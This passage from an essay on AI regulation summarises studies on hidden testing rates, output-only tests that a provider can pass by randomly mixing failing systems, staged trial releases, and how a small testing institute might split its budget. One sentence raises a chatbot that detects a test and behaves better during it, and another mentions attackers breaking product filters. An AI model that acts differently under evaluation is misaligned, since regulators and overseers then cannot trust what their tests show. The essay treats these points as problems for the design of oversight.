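Keeping the testing rate secret can fail to deter cheating. Suppose the fine is 50, as before, and the government tests 37% of systems and finds 60% of the faults in those it tests, but a developer thinks it tests only 10%. The developer expects cheating to cost it 3 (0.1 × 0.6 × 50) and to bring in 10, so it cheats. If the government had announced the real rate, the expected cost would have been about 11, which is more than the gain.

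Lin and colleagues also found that an auditor may need fewer checks as deletion requests increase, because the company then deletes less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. An auditor who sees more violations should not automatically run more tests on each company.

The company in this game has only one duty, so it can't learn from the announcement where to cut corners, as it could in Burnat and Davidson's game, which involves several harms. A government could announce how often it tests while keeping the questions and the next topic secret, but neither study tested that combination.

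### Tests that bad systems can pass

Deterrence also fails if a bad system can pass the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a test that uses only a system's outputs can keep bad providers out of a market without driving away good ones. In the paper's scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter, and its test results determine how much it can charge.

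Suppose the fee is 10, a system that passes can earn 20, and one that fails earns nothing. A provider that knows its system has a 40% chance of passing expects to earn 8 and stays out, while one with a 60% chance expects 12 and enters. The regulator doesn't need to see inside the system, because each provider uses what it privately knows to decide whether to apply.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a regulator requires more than 65% accuracy for each of two groups of patients. One system scores 90% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each request to one of the two at random, it scores 70% for both groups and passes without improving either system.

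The regulator can close this gap by rejecting any result that a mixture of failing systems could produce, but it would then also reject a single system that scored 70% for both groups. Long checklists are especially vulnerable to this problem because a system fails if it misses any one item. A single average score avoids the problem because a mixture's average can't exceed its best system's average, but an average can hide poor results for one group.

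The proof assumes that providers act rationally and know how well their systems will perform. Singh and colleagues study prediction systems, and their results would not hold for a chatbot that detects the test and behaves better during it. Under these conditions, they show that governments don't always need expensive access to discourage bad products.

### Limited release before full approval

Governments can also change the order of testing and release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a product can go on general sale or needs a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the product.

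They compare the two-stage rule with taxing developers for the harm they cause. In their model, developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are. A tax on future harm has little effect on a company that expects none, so the regulator can't set the tax at the right level without knowing what the company believes. In the model, the two-stage rule produces the best outcome for society without that knowledge.

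The chance that a trial with *μ* users gives an answer is (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users needed to make an answer certain and *α* is less than 1. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is 0.5, a trial with 100 users has a 10% chance of giving an answer, and one with 2,500 users has a 50% chance. Each additional user raises the chance by less than the one before, so even a small trial can be worthwhile.

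Financial regulators already use similar trials. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a trial that a developer chose to run.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, harm to others grows with the number of users, and the regulator can withdraw the product. Neither assumption holds for the worst cases. A single user might cause a disaster with a pathogen, and nobody can withdraw an AI model once people have downloaded its weights. For these risks, testing has to come before anyone outside the company gets access. The model also omits the fixed costs of a trial, which would matter to a small company.

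Under a two-stage rule, the regulator would use both kinds of testing. It has no user data at the first decision, so it has to rely mainly on generic evidence about similar systems and on tests of the underlying model. By the second decision, it has logs from real users and can test the product they used. It can then save most of its expensive system tests for the products it has held back.

### Practical rules for a small institute

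A small institute should usually screen AI models with shared generic tests before it tests any products. Suppose there are 100 products, and 20 of them have filters that an attacker could break to get dangerous help. Those 20 all run on three highly capable models, as do ten products with sound filters. If the institute spends its budget of 100 units testing 20 products chosen at random, on average it will test four of the faulty ones and find 1.2 faults.

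Now suppose it first screens all ten models on the market at a cost of 4 units each. The other 60 units pay for 12 tests, all of products built on the three capable models. On average, eight of those products will be faulty and the tests will find 2.4 faults, twice as many as without screening, even though the product tests are no better. If other institutes have already screened the models and share the results, it can run all 20 tests on products built on the capable models and will find four faults on average.

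Regulators can choose which products to test by the capability of the underlying model when the harm requires a capable model, because a weak model limits the damage if a filter breaks. This doesn't work for discrimination or privacy. A hiring tool built on a weak model can still reject people unfairly, so for these harms regulators should choose products by how many people they affect and how badly.

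Institutes should still test some products at random. Screening can underrate a model, and a developer that knows its product is exempt has no reason to fear a test. Random tests also show how many faults the screening misses.

Before paying for more research, an institute should check whether the last project worked. It can plant known faults in copies of an openly downloadable model and count how many the old and new methods find. If the new method doesn't find enough extra faults to make up for the tests the institute gave up to fund it, or won't stay useful long enough to do so, the money should go back to testing.

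An institute should leave some of its budget uncommitted at the start of the year. Companies change products after testing, and an incident such as the Hugging Face breach can make an unplanned investigation more urgent than the scheduled work. An institute with a budget of 100 units might spend 20 on screening with borrowed tests, 50 on products built on the most capable models and 10 on randomly chosen products, and keep 20 in reserve. These shares are a judgement and don't follow from the formulas. A larger institute should spend more on research, because it has more tests to improve and smaller institutes can use the results.
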